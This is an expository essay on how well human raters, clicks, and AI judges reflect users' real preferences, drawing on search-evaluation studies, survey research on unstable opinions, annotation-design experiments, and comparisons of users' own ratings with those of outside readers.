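Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims (2008), in *How Does Clickthrough Data Reflect Retrieval Quality?*, tested the method on the search engine of a large archive of scientific preprints. Common measures, such as the time to the first click or the share of searches without a click, did not reliably identify the better of two rankings, even when the rankings differed greatly in quality. Interleaving identified the better ranking quickly and reliably. The archive had no judges' grades, so the experiment could not compare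 clicks with them.

Radlinski and Craswell compared trained judges' grades with users' clicks on five pairs of rankings from a large commercial search engine. The judges had graded the top ten results for about 12,000 queries, and the researchers collected roughly 200,000 searches with clicks for each pair. Across the five pairs, the difference in NDCG, a ranking score calculated from the judges' grades, correlated at 0.88 with the strength of users' preference as shown by their clicks. About 5,000 judged queries were as reliable as 50,000 user searches for comparing two rankings.

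The comparison covered only five pairs of search engine versions, and three of those pairs came from the same three versions. The judged gain from the first version to the third is the sum of the gains from the two steps between, so those pairs aren't three independent tests. Judges and users agreed on all three, and on a fourth pair in which one version handled rare queries better. The fifth pair differed by a small adjustment that affected many queries slightly, the kind of change developers often have to decide on. The judges' NDCG scores could not separate these two versions even with 10,000 queries, but users' clicks significantly favored the one the developers had expected to be worse.

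The judged scores also reflected ranking changes that users may never have noticed. Between the first and third versions, NDCG changed for 82% of queries, but in only 40% of searches did anyone click a result below the point where the two rankings began to differ. Most people who typed "facebook" clicked the first result, so the order of the others made no difference to them. A single grade for each page also can't represent people who want different pages from the same query. Most people who typed "usps" went to the US Postal Service's home page, but many of the others wanted its package-tracking page.

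In 2012, Chapelle and colleagues extended the comparison of interleaving with judges in *Large-scale validation and analysis of interleaved search evaluation*, using data from two major commercial search engines and a search system for scientific literature. *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search* compared interleaving with A/B tests, which give each version to a separate group of users. In ten experiments, the two methods' results correlated highly, and interleaving was 60 times as sensitive. But a click mostly reflects how promising a result looks before the user reads it. A misleading title can win clicks, and a result whose summary already answers the question may get none.

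### When worse results raised the figures

Live figures can be badly misleading. Kohavi and colleagues at Microsoft reported that a fault in an experiment on Bing, the company's search engine, gave users much worse results but raised both queries per user and revenue per user. People probably had to search again to find what they wanted, and the advertisements probably looked better next to poor results. Participants with degraded engines in the laboratory had also entered more queries. A company that took either figure as its goal would have concluded that the fault was an improvement.

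The number of queries per user is a product of two things:

queries per user = sessions per user × queries per session

A session is one visit to the search engine, which may include several queries on the same task. Suppose users average ten visits a month and need two queries per visit, for a total of 20 queries each. If a fault makes them need three queries per visit, the total rises to 30. If some users then switch to a competitor and the average falls to eight visits, the total is 24, still higher than before the fault. Sessions per user drops from ten to eight, which correctly reflects that people are leaving.

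Sessions per user is the better measure because people who find what they need have a reason to come back with their next question. Queries per session is ambiguous, since a second query can mean frustration or curiosity. But sessions per user changes slowly. People may keep returning out of habit or because the engine is the default on their phone, so a short experiment may end before they change their routine.

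### Language models as judges and AI-written answers

Search companies now use language models to do some of the judging. In *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, Thomas and Craswell (2023), both at Microsoft, took careful feedback from real searchers and chose the model and prompt that agreed with it best. The model could then grade large numbers of results. It was as accurate as human labelers and as useful for identifying the best systems and the hardest queries.

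This result does not mean that either the model or the labelers matched searchers perfectly. Simple rewordings of the prompt also changed the model's performance unpredictably, so a company can't assume that a sensible prompt will work. The important change is that the model had to match searchers instead of paid labelers. A model that developers select for agreeing with paid labelers may inherit the labelers' mistakes about users, which feedback from searchers can expose.

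AI-written answers make judging harder, because a search engine now combines several sources into one text. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, describe a system for the Chinese social platform RedNote. Language models and fixed rules score each answer on two sets of criteria. The first covers requirements such as factual support, basic quality and correct format. The second covers what should make an answer useful, such as addressing the user's intent, putting the main point first and avoiding repetition. The reward for training is

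R = B × U

where B is essentially the geometric mean of the first set of scores and U a weighted average of the second. If an answer scores 1, 1 and 0.1 on three basic requirements, B is the cube root of 0.1, or about 0.46. The answer then loses more than half its reward however useful it seems. With an ordinary average, B would be 0.7, and a pleasant style could more easily make up for an invented fact.

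Two groups of human experts calibrate the model judges. One group sees only the query and the answer, to approximate a user's experience. The other also sees the model judge's reasoning and the cited evidence, which helps it catch errors that look plausible. Senior experts settle disagreements between the groups. This separates how an answer looks to a reader from whether the evidence supports it, but even the experts in the first group didn't ask the question themselves.

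RedNote then tested the system on its users against the version already in use. The "valid consumption rate", a measure of engagement, rose by 1.03%, and the rate at which people searched again fell by 2.81%. The test compared whole systems, so it doesn't show how much the calibrated judges contributed. Given what happened at Bing, fewer repeat searches are more encouraging than more queries would have been. But people who believe a fluent but wrong answer also have no reason to search again.

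## What survey research says about raters' answers

Preference labels are harder to check than search judgments. When a search judge and a searcher disagree, researchers can often tell who was right by rereading the page. But a rater who has to choose between two responses will choose one whether or not they prefer it. Survey researchers have studied this problem since the 1960s, because survey respondents also give opinions on policies they have never thought about.

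### Answers without opinions

The political scientist Philip Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, used a survey that asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Many people switched sides between interviews. If they had been gradually changing their minds, their answers should have matched less well after four years than after two, but they matched about equally well. Converse concluded that some people held a fixed opinion and the rest gave more or less random answers, which are called non-attitudes.

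Raters can agree fairly often even when many of their labels are non-attitudes. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. About that rate would result if they all agreed on 45% of the pairs and chose at random on the other 55%, in which case more than half the labels would express no preference. It would also result if every label expressed a preference and 84% of raters preferred the same response in each pair.

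People who have an opinion may also not bother to work out what it is. Jon Krosnick's *Response Strategies for Coping with the Cognitive Demands of Attitude Measures in Surveys* (1991) divides careful answering into four steps: understanding the question, recalling what is relevant, forming a judgment, and matching it to one of the options. People who "satisfice" rush or skip steps and settle for an answer that is good enough. They may take the first acceptable option or agree with any statement they are given. Krosnick expected more satisficing when the question is hard and when people have less ability or motivation to answer it. A rater comparing two long answers about tax law at the end of a shift may meet all of these conditions. But in a 2023 review of work on RLHF, Kaufmann and colleagues knew of no study that had measured such response biases or fatigue in its raters.

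Random answers pull the reward model's predictions toward 50%, which wastes money but favors neither response. Always choosing the response on the left has much the same effect, provided the software shuffles the positions. But if raters save time by choosing whichever response has more headings, the reward model will learn to give higher scores to responses with more headings.

### Preferences formed while answering

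In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed people pairs of bets with nearly equal expected value. In a typical pair, one bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the other offered a one-in-three chance of winning $16 and a two-in-three chance of losing $2. People often chose to play the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. In one experiment, 127 of 173 participants did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversals among gamblers playing for their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

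The usual explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning it. Slovic (1995) argues in *The Construction of Preference* that people often have no ready-made ranking and build one from whatever the question brings to mind. Such preferences are sincere, but they may not carry over to another setting. A rater might choose the more careful of two responses when they appear side by side, but score the livelier one higher when each appears alone.

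Raters with stable preferences can also be judging different things. A question has measurement invariance if people who are alike in the quality it measures are equally likely to give each answer, whatever group they belong to. Suppose one group takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean supportive. A dry, detailed AI response gets 90 from the first group and 50 from the second, and a blander one gets 70 from both. With equal numbers in each group, both responses average 70. Hiring more people from the first group would put the detailed response ahead, even though no rater had changed their mind.

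If raters disagree because they value different things, a developer could train a model to adapt to each person, but if they disagree because they read the question differently, the developer should rewrite it.

### Checking whether raters repeat themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues apply this research to AI training data. They sort raters' answers into four types, and suggest a different treatment for each:

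| Type of answer | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | One person gave the same friendly greeting 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | One person gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artifact | One person gave a reply that only repeated the user's message 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the rater |
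| Genuine preference | One person gave a reply agreeing with a political statement 63 and 85 | Train on it, and keep real disagreements |

One proposed way to tell the types apart is to check whether a rater gives similar answers when the same item comes back later, when it is reworded without changing its meaning, when the order changes, and when other items involve the same value. On a 100-point scale, for example, a rater's consistency over time could be the share of repeated items on which the two scores are within 15 points of each other. None of these checks would detect a rater who consistently misreads the question.

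The greeting comes from PRISM, a dataset in which paid participants held their own conversations with chatbots and scored the replies. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of very similar items scored by the same person. In 136 of them (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. The 20% figure overstates the inconsistency, because only 65 of the 136 pairs contained identical replies, and people may reasonably score different replies differently. The researchers closely examined the 44 cases in which the prompt, reply and model were all identical, and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

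The 25 non-attitudes are 57% of cases chosen for being inconsistent, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. The researchers also relied on their own view of whether anyone could have a preference about the content. They called all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar exchanges non-attitudes because they could not think of one. But PRISM's participants often saw several replies side by side. They could reasonably give a plain greeting a high score next to a rambling one and a low score next to a warmer one, much as a synthetic voice's score depends on the other voices in the test.

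The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). The researchers paid 100 people to rate how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. A language model wrote the prompts, and the researchers chose nearly two thirds of them from the middle of the range, where people disagree most. Participants rated only the prompts, so the data don't show which responses they preferred.

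Ghafouri and colleagues looked at three pairs of these prompts that they judged to mean the same thing. In 17% of cases, a person's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a request for much the same thing in different technical words. Across all participants, the first wording averaged 80 and the second 65. On a harmless pair of questions about Goldman Sachs executives, only 5% of people had a gap of more than 30 points. Three pairs are too few to estimate how often wording matters, but the reactor pair shows that it can matter a great deal.

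### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

The paper's appendix supports a weaker claim than its best-known result, which is that removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority's harm label on 18.6% of prompts and raised mean ratings by about 13 points.

The researchers grouped the prompts by theme, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each person and theme:

inconsistency = variance of the person's scores within the theme / variance of their scores on random sets of prompts

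A ratio of 1 means someone's scores were as spread out within a theme as across unrelated prompts, and a lower ratio means they were more uniform within a theme. The average ratio was clearly below 1, so most people's ratings had some structure. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about half that, or 6.6 points.

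To label each prompt, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took their majority verdict on whether the prompt scored above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters, as a developer might, reversed the label on 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%) compared with drawing from everyone. Drawing only from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. The published figure of 18.7%, or 28 prompts, appears to add the two. Some labels would probably also change if the researchers kept a random half of the raters, since many prompts were borderline by design, but they don't report that comparison.

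A larger problem is that the ratio doesn't measure whether people give the same answer to the same question, because every prompt in a theme is different. Li and colleagues built their prompts to range from harmless to dangerous. Suppose a theme includes a parent asking how predators win children's trust and a predator asking for the same tactics. Someone who scores both at 95 has no variance on the pair and counts as consistent. Someone who gives the parent 20 and the predator 95 counts as inconsistent, although the second person judged more carefully. This could also explain why the "consistent" raters were stricter, if they tended to score everything in an alarming theme as harmful.

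Filtering by this ratio would therefore remove many of the more permissive raters, some of whom may be permissive for good reasons, and shift the training data toward stricter judgments. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so the filter may not exclude any particular demographic group. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting in this way produces a better reward model.

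Political scientists had a similar dispute over Converse's results. In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), Christopher Achen argued that vague questions caused much of the instability in people's answers. Once he corrected for measurement error, their underlying opinions looked far more stable. A rater who wavers over a neutral answer about Kanye West may likewise understand both sides of a hard question. If a developer discarded hard questions, the remaining labels would mostly be for questions with obvious answers.

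Repeating identical items is a better test than the ratio, and it is cheap. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 labeling task costs $250. They also recommend letting raters answer "unsure", so that they at least don't have to invent a preference.

### How the design of the task changes the labels

The evidence is stronger when researchers randomly assign people to different versions of the same task, because differences in the labels must then come from the version or from chance. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) asked 917 online workers to mark tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. The workers all read the same definitions and examples, but each used one of five layouts, assigned at random. The five groups labeled the same 3,000 tweets.

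With both questions on one screen, workers marked 51.6% of tweets as offensive and 26.8% as hate speech. When they answered one question about all their tweets before starting on the other, they marked 59.0% as offensive if that question came first and 54.4% if it came second. For hate speech, the figures were 33.5% and 31.8%. Kern and colleagues suggest that workers marked fewer tweets in the second round because they were tired. They suspect that the single screen, which produced the fewest labels of both kinds, is the most common layout in practice because it takes the fewest clicks.

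The researchers then trained language models on each set of labels. Models trained on the single-screen labels were the worst at recognizing offensive language across all the test data. Their accuracy, averaged over offensive and inoffensive tweets, was 77%, compared with 79% to 80% for the other layouts. Hate speech has no agreed standard to check labels against, so no layout is obviously the right one. Stephanie Eckman, Barbara Plank and Frauke Kreuter (2024) argue in *Position: Insights from Survey Methodology Can Improve Training Data* that AI developers should therefore borrow survey researchers' methods for finding and reducing such effects.

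Researchers can also steer raters on purpose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), people compared short routes taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. They first learned that the vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for a coin and gained 50 for reaching its goal. Routes can sensibly be compared by the points they earned or by how far they fell short of the best possible driving from where they started. These methods can conflict because a lucky starting position can produce a high score despite poor decisions.

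Some people saw the points on the screen as they chose, some saw the shortfall, and others saw neither. Nobody told them to use the numbers, but the groups that saw a number made choices that fitted it significantly better than those of people who saw neither. These groups had 39 to 43 people each. In a second experiment, with ten people in each group, training people in one way of comparing routes also moved their choices toward it. Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices significantly toward counting points, while asking about "better decision-making" had no clear effect. Only nine people answered each version, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

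Everyone in these experiments had learned the same scoring rules, so the differences came from how people applied the rules. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see this as useful, since an algorithm learns more accurately when people's choices fit the assumptions built into it. But labels that fit those assumptions better do not necessarily match what users want any better. A chatbot developer would have to know what users want before training raters to judge by it.

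Raters' beliefs about a system can also affect their answers. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, showed some people a video of a self-driving car driving well, others a video of it crashing, and a third group no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, but faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other. People who saw the crash preferred caution more than people who saw good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence, from 138 of the original 259 participants.

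It can be sensible to consider the car's ability, because a route along a cliff is only good for a car that can stay on it. When Dandekar and colleagues simulated an agent that often made random moves, it performed best after training on preferences that allowed for those mistakes. The same may apply to chatbots. A rater who thinks a model often invents facts might prefer a hedged answer, while a user who trusts it might want a direct one. In work by Treiman and colleagues, cited by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, people who believed they were training an AI sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it the norms they wanted it to follow. Those answers show how people think an AI should behave, which may differ from how they want it to treat them.

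### Choices with nothing at stake

Economists have measured how far people's stated choices differ from their real ones. In a typical experiment, some people say what they would pay for a product and others have to pay with their own money. People usually offer more when the payment is hypothetical, a gap known as hypothetical bias. James Murphy and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, collected 83 comparisons from 28 studies. The median ratio of hypothetical to real payments was 1.35, so people typically overstated what they would pay by about a third. The mean ratio was about 2.6, because a minority of comparisons had very large gaps.

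These ratios don't apply directly to raters. The studies compare people's imagined and real decisions for themselves, while a rater doesn't say what they would pay for an answer and usually judges it on someone else's behalf. Paying raters more doesn't give them a stake in the answer, since their pay normally doesn't depend on whether the user is happy with it. A developer could give them a stake by rewarding them for correctly predicting the user's own rating, but this would make them better at predicting what users approve of, which may not be what serves users later.

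Overstating the value of every option also need not change which one people rank highest. In *Are Choice Experiments Incentive Compatible?*, Jayson Lusk and Ted Schroeder (2004) offered people steaks of different quality. Those who did not have to pay overstated how much they would spend on steak, but the extra amount they said they would pay for a better steak was generally not significantly different from the extra amount among those who did have to pay. RLHF relies on comparisons between responses, so raters who are too generous to both may still rank them correctly.

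Raters and users are more likely to rank options differently when one option puts a greater burden on the user. A rater can admire a 12-step plan for reorganizing someone's finances without having to carry it out, while the user may prefer three steps they will complete. Having no stake can also be an advantage, as it was for the forum readers who told people they were wrong about their own quarrels.

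### Paid respondents who use AI

Researchers now also have to ask whether a person answered at all. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that a study found little sign of AI agents on nearly all the online survey platforms it examined. The study's researchers work with Prolific, which recruits paid participants and so benefits from trust in online samples. The study covered about 4,800 responses from 12 platforms and flagged fewer than 1% as probably not human, according to *AI Chatbot Integrity, AAPOR 2026 and AI Day for Federal Statistics* (2026). In a test, the detection tool had caught all 125 surveys that chatbots completed for the researchers.

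Amazon's Mechanical Turk was the exception, at 16%. The flagged answers there were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension. A capable chatbot would probably have done better, so the answers suggest old-fashioned scripts more than modern chatbots.

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* gives much higher figures. On seven platforms, between 6% and 41% of participants failed tests designed to detect AI agents, compared with 2.4% of people who took the tests in person. If people online also failed 2.4% of the time and the tests caught every agent, about 4% to 40% of participants would be AI agents, depending on the platform. People online may fail more often because they are distracted, which would make these estimates too high. The two studies used different tests and samples, so it is still unclear how common AI agents are, but both suggest that the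 rate varies greatly between platforms.

A test for automated agents can also miss people who only use AI for help. *Who Answered This Survey?* distinguishes fake accounts with nobody behind them from real participants who have an AI agent complete the survey and collect the payment themselves. In a study of opinions about hydrogen energy, described in The Quantum Record's *Fraudulent Data Influencing Decision-Making*, human coders judged 7.5% of Mechanical Turk answers likely to be AI-generated, compared with 0.8% in a managed panel. Many of the suspicious answers had passed attention checks. Overall, the Mechanical Turk answers were also longer, more polished and more relevant than the panel's. If AI use partly explains this, a client who judges raters by the quality of their written explanations might reward those who use AI.

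These figures come from surveys, whereas AI companies often hire raters through contractors who train and supervise them. That supervision may reduce cheating, but raters who compare chatbot responses all day could easily use a chatbot to do it faster. Consistency checks may not catch them, because a chatbot can answer much more consistently than a tired person. The developer would then be training on another model's preferences while believing that they came from people.

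## The same conversation rated by its user and by an outsider

Even a careful, consistent rater may judge a conversation differently from the person who had it. Researchers can test this by collecting a first-party rating of each finished conversation, from the person who took part, and a third-party rating, from someone who only read it. Both people rate the same text, so any difference between their ratings must come from the people themselves, their instructions or chance.

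The studies from before 2025 used chatbots that are now obsolete, so we can learn little from them about today's assistants. They are still useful for testing whether ratings from people who only read a conversation can replace ratings from the users who had it.

### Reading a conversation instead of having it

*Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) used 1,920 conversations between crowd workers and four chatbots. Each worker received an emotion and a situation to act out, had a short conversation in that role, and then rated it. For each conversation, the researchers later paid three other workers on Mechanical Turk to read it and answer the same questions.

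The readers barely agreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.11 for overall quality and 0.05 for politeness, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Their scores correlated with the participants' scores at only 0.32 for single conversations, but at 0.97 when averaged for each chatbot.

The first figure measures agreement on single responses or conversations (item-level agreement), and the second measures agreement on the averages of whole systems (system-level agreement). System-level agreement is usually higher because errors cancel out in the averages. Each chatbot's average covered 480 conversations, so if readers' scores are typically off by one point and the errors are independent, the average is typically off by only 1/√480, or about 0.05 points. But averaging does not remove a bias that all readers share, such as a liking for long replies.

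The 0.97 is also weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because it is a Pearson correlation, which one very poor chatbot can push up even if readers put the others in the wrong order. The Spearman correlation, which considers only the order, was 0.61 and not statistically significant. Both figures appear to rest on eight points, two for each chatbot (one from happy scenarios and one from sad). The readers' scores clearly separated only one chatbot from the rest. They also did not differ significantly between happy and sad scenarios, although participants' scores did.

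Noise explains part of the low item-level correlation. If one reader's scores have a reliability of 0.11, the average of three readers has a reliability of about

3 × 0.11 / (1 + 2 × 0.11) = 0.27

Reader scores that noisy could correlate with participants' scores at no more than √0.27, or about 0.52, even if the participants' scores were measured perfectly, so the observed correlation is 0.32 out of a possible 0.52. By the same arithmetic, hiring more readers would raise the correlation to at most about 0.6. The remaining gap between 0.6 and 1 would come from noise in the participants' own scores and from real differences between taking part in a conversation and reading it.

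GPT-4, given detailed instructions, matched the participants' ratings more closely than the human readers did. Its scores had a Spearman correlation with the participants' scores of 0.58 for single conversations and 0.83 for the chatbots' averages. However, the participants were themselves paid workers acting out an assigned sadness, and people who are actually sad may rate such conversations differently.

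Other research finds that outsiders struggle to judge the social side of a conversation. Svikhnushina and Pu report that Komatani, Takeda and Okada (2023) found significant differences between how participants and outsiders perceived the same dialogues. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) had outsiders rate conversations with systems that recommend products or films. Averaged ratings were moderately reliable for accuracy, usefulness and satisfaction, but much less so for rapport and for how human the system seemed. Many of the separate ratings also reflected one general impression, which psychologists call a halo effect, so a developer who asks raters to score several qualities may get roughly the same score for each.

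### Users with their own purposes

In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) put Meta's chatbot of the same name on a public website, where people who chose to use it could give any message a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers then asked crowd workers whether they liked or disliked a random sample of the messages that users had rated. The workers agreed with 70% of users' likes and 79% of their dislikes.

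These figures depend on how the researchers combined the workers' answers. Three workers judged each message, and it counted as disliked if any of them disliked it. The published 79% therefore overstates how well a single worker detects a user's dislike. All three workers liked the other 21% of the messages that users disliked. If they judged independently, each liked about 59% of those messages, since 0.59³ is about 0.21, and so would have caught only 41% of users' dislikes. By the same calculation, each liked about 89% of the messages that users liked, since 0.89³ is about 0.70. Workers probably shared some opinions, so a single worker's true detection rate may be higher than 41%.

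Workers and users also gave different reasons for disliking messages. Workers classed 73% of the messages they disliked as off topic and 27% as nonsensical or incorrect. For users, the shares were about 47% and 40%. A user who asked about their own town or favorite band may recognize a false statement that a worker would have to look up. But users' votes are not always sincere. The researchers suspected that some disagreements came from users trying to mislead the chatbot, and workers judged 31% of users' own messages to be bad, often because they were rude.

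*Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2024) compared users and outsiders in more detail. Over 45 days, 51 university students and staff asked questions they wanted answered. Existing systems weren't good enough, so 25 other people played the AI and looked up the answers. Users graded each conversation from 0 to 4. Nine outsiders, working in groups of three, then read conversations and tried to grade them from the user's perspective.

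The outsiders' median grade matched the user's exactly in 33% of conversations. When the researchers merged the top two grades, "satisfied" and "highly satisfied", agreement rose to 62%. Both figures were slightly higher for single replies, at 39% and 68%. Outsiders did better at comparisons. When a user had graded two conversations differently, the outsiders favored the one the user had graded higher 71% to 79% of the time, depending on how the researchers combined the outsiders' grades.

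The outsiders then reconsidered their grades, saw one another's, and met to discuss the conversations on which they still disagreed. Their agreement with one another rose from slightly worse than chance to almost perfect (−0.13 to 0.96, where 0 is chance), but their exact agreement with users rose only from 33% to 35%. A company that judged its raters by how well they agree with one another would have seen a large improvement, even though the raters had mostly learned to match one another rather than the users.

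Agreement among the outsiders before any discussion was more informative about the user's grade. When all three independently gave the same grade, the user agreed 91% of the time, with the top two grades merged. When they split two to one, the user agreed with the majority in 68% of conversations and with the dissenter in 22%. The conversations with unanimous grades may have been easier to judge, but a developer could still use split grades to decide which conversations to ask users about.

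In 33 conversations, the user's grade and the outsiders' differed by at least two points. The user gave the lower grade in 29 of them. The most common complaint was that answers were too short to be useful, though three users found them too long. Two complained about slow replies, a delay that outsiders don't experience when they read a finished transcript.

Raters of voice assistants can often use what the user did next to judge a reply. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning for Efficient User Satisfaction Prediction in Conversational Agents* (Kachuee, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) describes about 891,000 sessions with Amazon's Alexa that trained annotators labeled as satisfying or not. In one example, Alexa hears a request to call Chris and does so. The user stops the call, asks for Christina, and talks to her for two minutes. Alexa had misheard the name, so the annotators labeled its first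 reply unsatisfying, although it looks correct on its own.

Kachuee and colleagues call these labels user satisfaction but don't compare them with customers' own ratings. According to Chu and colleagues, Bodigutla and colleagues, who work on voice assistants, found that raters' scores for single replies correlated highly with users' own. That result is plausible for requests such as canceling an alarm, where success is easy to recognize. Chu and colleagues also cite an experiment on conversational searches in which users and crowd workers agreed only weakly, though their ratings followed similar patterns.

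### Why an agreement rate is not enough

Suppose that users compare 100 pairs of responses from two systems and prefer system A in 60 pairs and system B in 40. Raters judge the same pairs and agree with users on 70 of them. How often raters prefer A depends on where the 30 disagreements fall:

| Where raters disagree with users | Calculation | Pairs in which raters prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 60 × 0.7 + 40 × 0.3 | about 54 |
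| Only where users chose A | 60 − 30 | 30 |
| Only where users chose B | 60 + 30 | 90 |

In the first case, raters still favor the right system, but by a smaller margin. With only 100 pairs, A would get fewer than half the raters' votes by chance about one time in six. More pairs would make that less likely. In the second case, raters favor the wrong system by a wide margin, and collecting more labels would only make the developer more confident in the mistake. In the third case, raters favor the right system but greatly exaggerate its lead.

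The same raters can therefore be reliable for one comparison and misleading for another. Raters who miss errors in code but judge prose well could rank two writing assistants correctly and still prefer the worse of two coding assistants, even if they agreed with users 70% of the time in both comparisons. BlenderBot 3's agreement rates, 70% for likes and 79% for dislikes, show that agreement can differ by verdict, but not whether raters mistakenly favored any particular kind of message.

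Training makes systematic disagreement between raters and users worse, because the assistant learns to produce more of whatever raters consistently overvalue, even for requests no rater has judged.

Developers can check for this by comparing which system users and raters prefer overall, and by calculating agreement separately for different kinds of request and response. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) applies a related method to AI judges, which are language models that score other models' responses. It groups items by how much human raters agreed about them and finds that a single overall score hides how much the results vary between groups.

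### What an outsider doesn't know

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) note in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* that people may find it harder to rate conversations they weren't part of, and that crowd workers and experts may not be a system's intended audience. Outsiders don't know the user's goal, mood or prior knowledge, or whether the answer later worked.

Developers' goals are especially hard to infer, because the code they paste into a chat may be a small part of a larger project. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) therefore asks annotators to look for signs of satisfaction in the developer's next message, rather than judge whether the AI's answer was correct. Annotators choose "Cannot Judge" if they can't decide within about three minutes.

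Which of two answers is better can depend on how much the user knows. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) had AI judges compare models' solutions to coding problems from the viewpoints of several imagined users. On the original problems, GPT-5.1 beat the smaller model GPT-OSS-20B in 3% of comparisons judged for a beginner and 91% of those judged for an advanced programmer. When the researchers rewrote the problems as a beginner might ask them, GPT-5.1 won 77% of the beginner's comparisons. An AI was standing in for the beginner, and real beginners may differ less from experts. But a rater who knows nothing about the user still has to judge from one of these viewpoints, probably without noticing.

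*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions people said they had expressed in written posts with the emotions outsiders read into them. Six people and five language models labeled each post. Their agreement with the writers ranged from no better than chance to 0.45, where 1 is perfect, depending on the emotion and the labeler. The language models did better than the human outsiders on most emotions. A post gives less context than a conversation, so agreement may be somewhat higher for chats.

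Users often don't know whether an answer worked when they rate it, either. Someone who rates a recipe before cooking it knows no more about the result than an outside rater. An outsider who sees the rest of the conversation may even know more, like the annotators who saw the second request to call Christina. But the conversation usually doesn't show what happened after it ended.

Outside raters can also be useful because they don't know what users have heard about a model. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports that users' evaluations of language models reflected their expectations more than the models' performance. The researchers gave participants different descriptions of the models, then had outside raters score a sample of the participants' work without knowing which model or description each participant had received. A user who has heard that a model is excellent may give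 it credit for mediocre work, while a rater who hasn't heard this can judge the work itself. First-party ratings are better evidence of what users approve of, but not always better evidence of quality.

### AI judges as stand-ins for users

AI judges are cheap, and in Svikhnushina and Pu's study one matched participants' ratings more closely than human readers did. But many newer studies compare AI judges with outsiders instead of users. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), paid annotators guessed which of two systems the user would find more satisfying. Two annotators gave the same answer 47% of the time, while the AI judges matched an annotator 59% of the time. Much of the disagreement concerned ties, which annotators chose far more often than the AI judges did. An AI judge can therefore predict an outsider's answer about as well as a second outsider can, but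 that comparison didn't include the users' own judgments.

Some papers use the word "satisfaction" for such scores. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) measured "human satisfaction" by having a DeepSeek model grade conversations, with no ratings from the users themselves. Reviewers then checked the grades against signs such as thanks or complaints in the users' messages, and agreed with them in over 87% of cases.

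*GAUGE* (2026) shows that such a check can miss whether the AI completed the user's task. Three people rated how satisfactory they found 150 conversations between an AI customer-service agent and a simulated customer. Unlike the readers of the older chatbots' conversations, these raters agreed well, and two current AI judges matched their ratings about as closely as the raters matched one another (correlations of 0.83 and 0.85). Yet the agent had failed at the customer's task in 57.5% of the conversations that people rated as satisfactory, almost exactly the failure rate in the whole sample, so a satisfactory rating was no evidence of success.

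AI judges did better when they had to check whether the agent had resolved the task under the company's rules. Of the conversations they accepted, 20% had failed, compared with 40% of all conversations in that sample. So the judges had failed earlier partly because of what the researchers asked them. A real customer might have a pleasant conversation and notice only days later that the refund never arrived.

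Access to the user's goal also matters. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a language model played a user who asked an AI agent to do tasks on a computer. The simulated user judged the results, as did another AI and two people who took no part in the conversation. The people agreed more with the outside AI, but the simulated user, which had a full description of the user's goal, was better at telling successful results from failures. Choosing between the two AI judges by their agreement with people would therefore have favored the less accurate one.

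In *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, Hong and Potteiger (2026) had GPT-4.1 read customer support conversations at a consumer-goods company and predict each customer's satisfaction from 1 to 5. Their employer, Dimension Labs, sells this kind of analysis. In 385 chats that customers had also rated, the predictions correlated at 0.65 with the customers' ratings. On average, the predictions were about as high as the customers' ratings.

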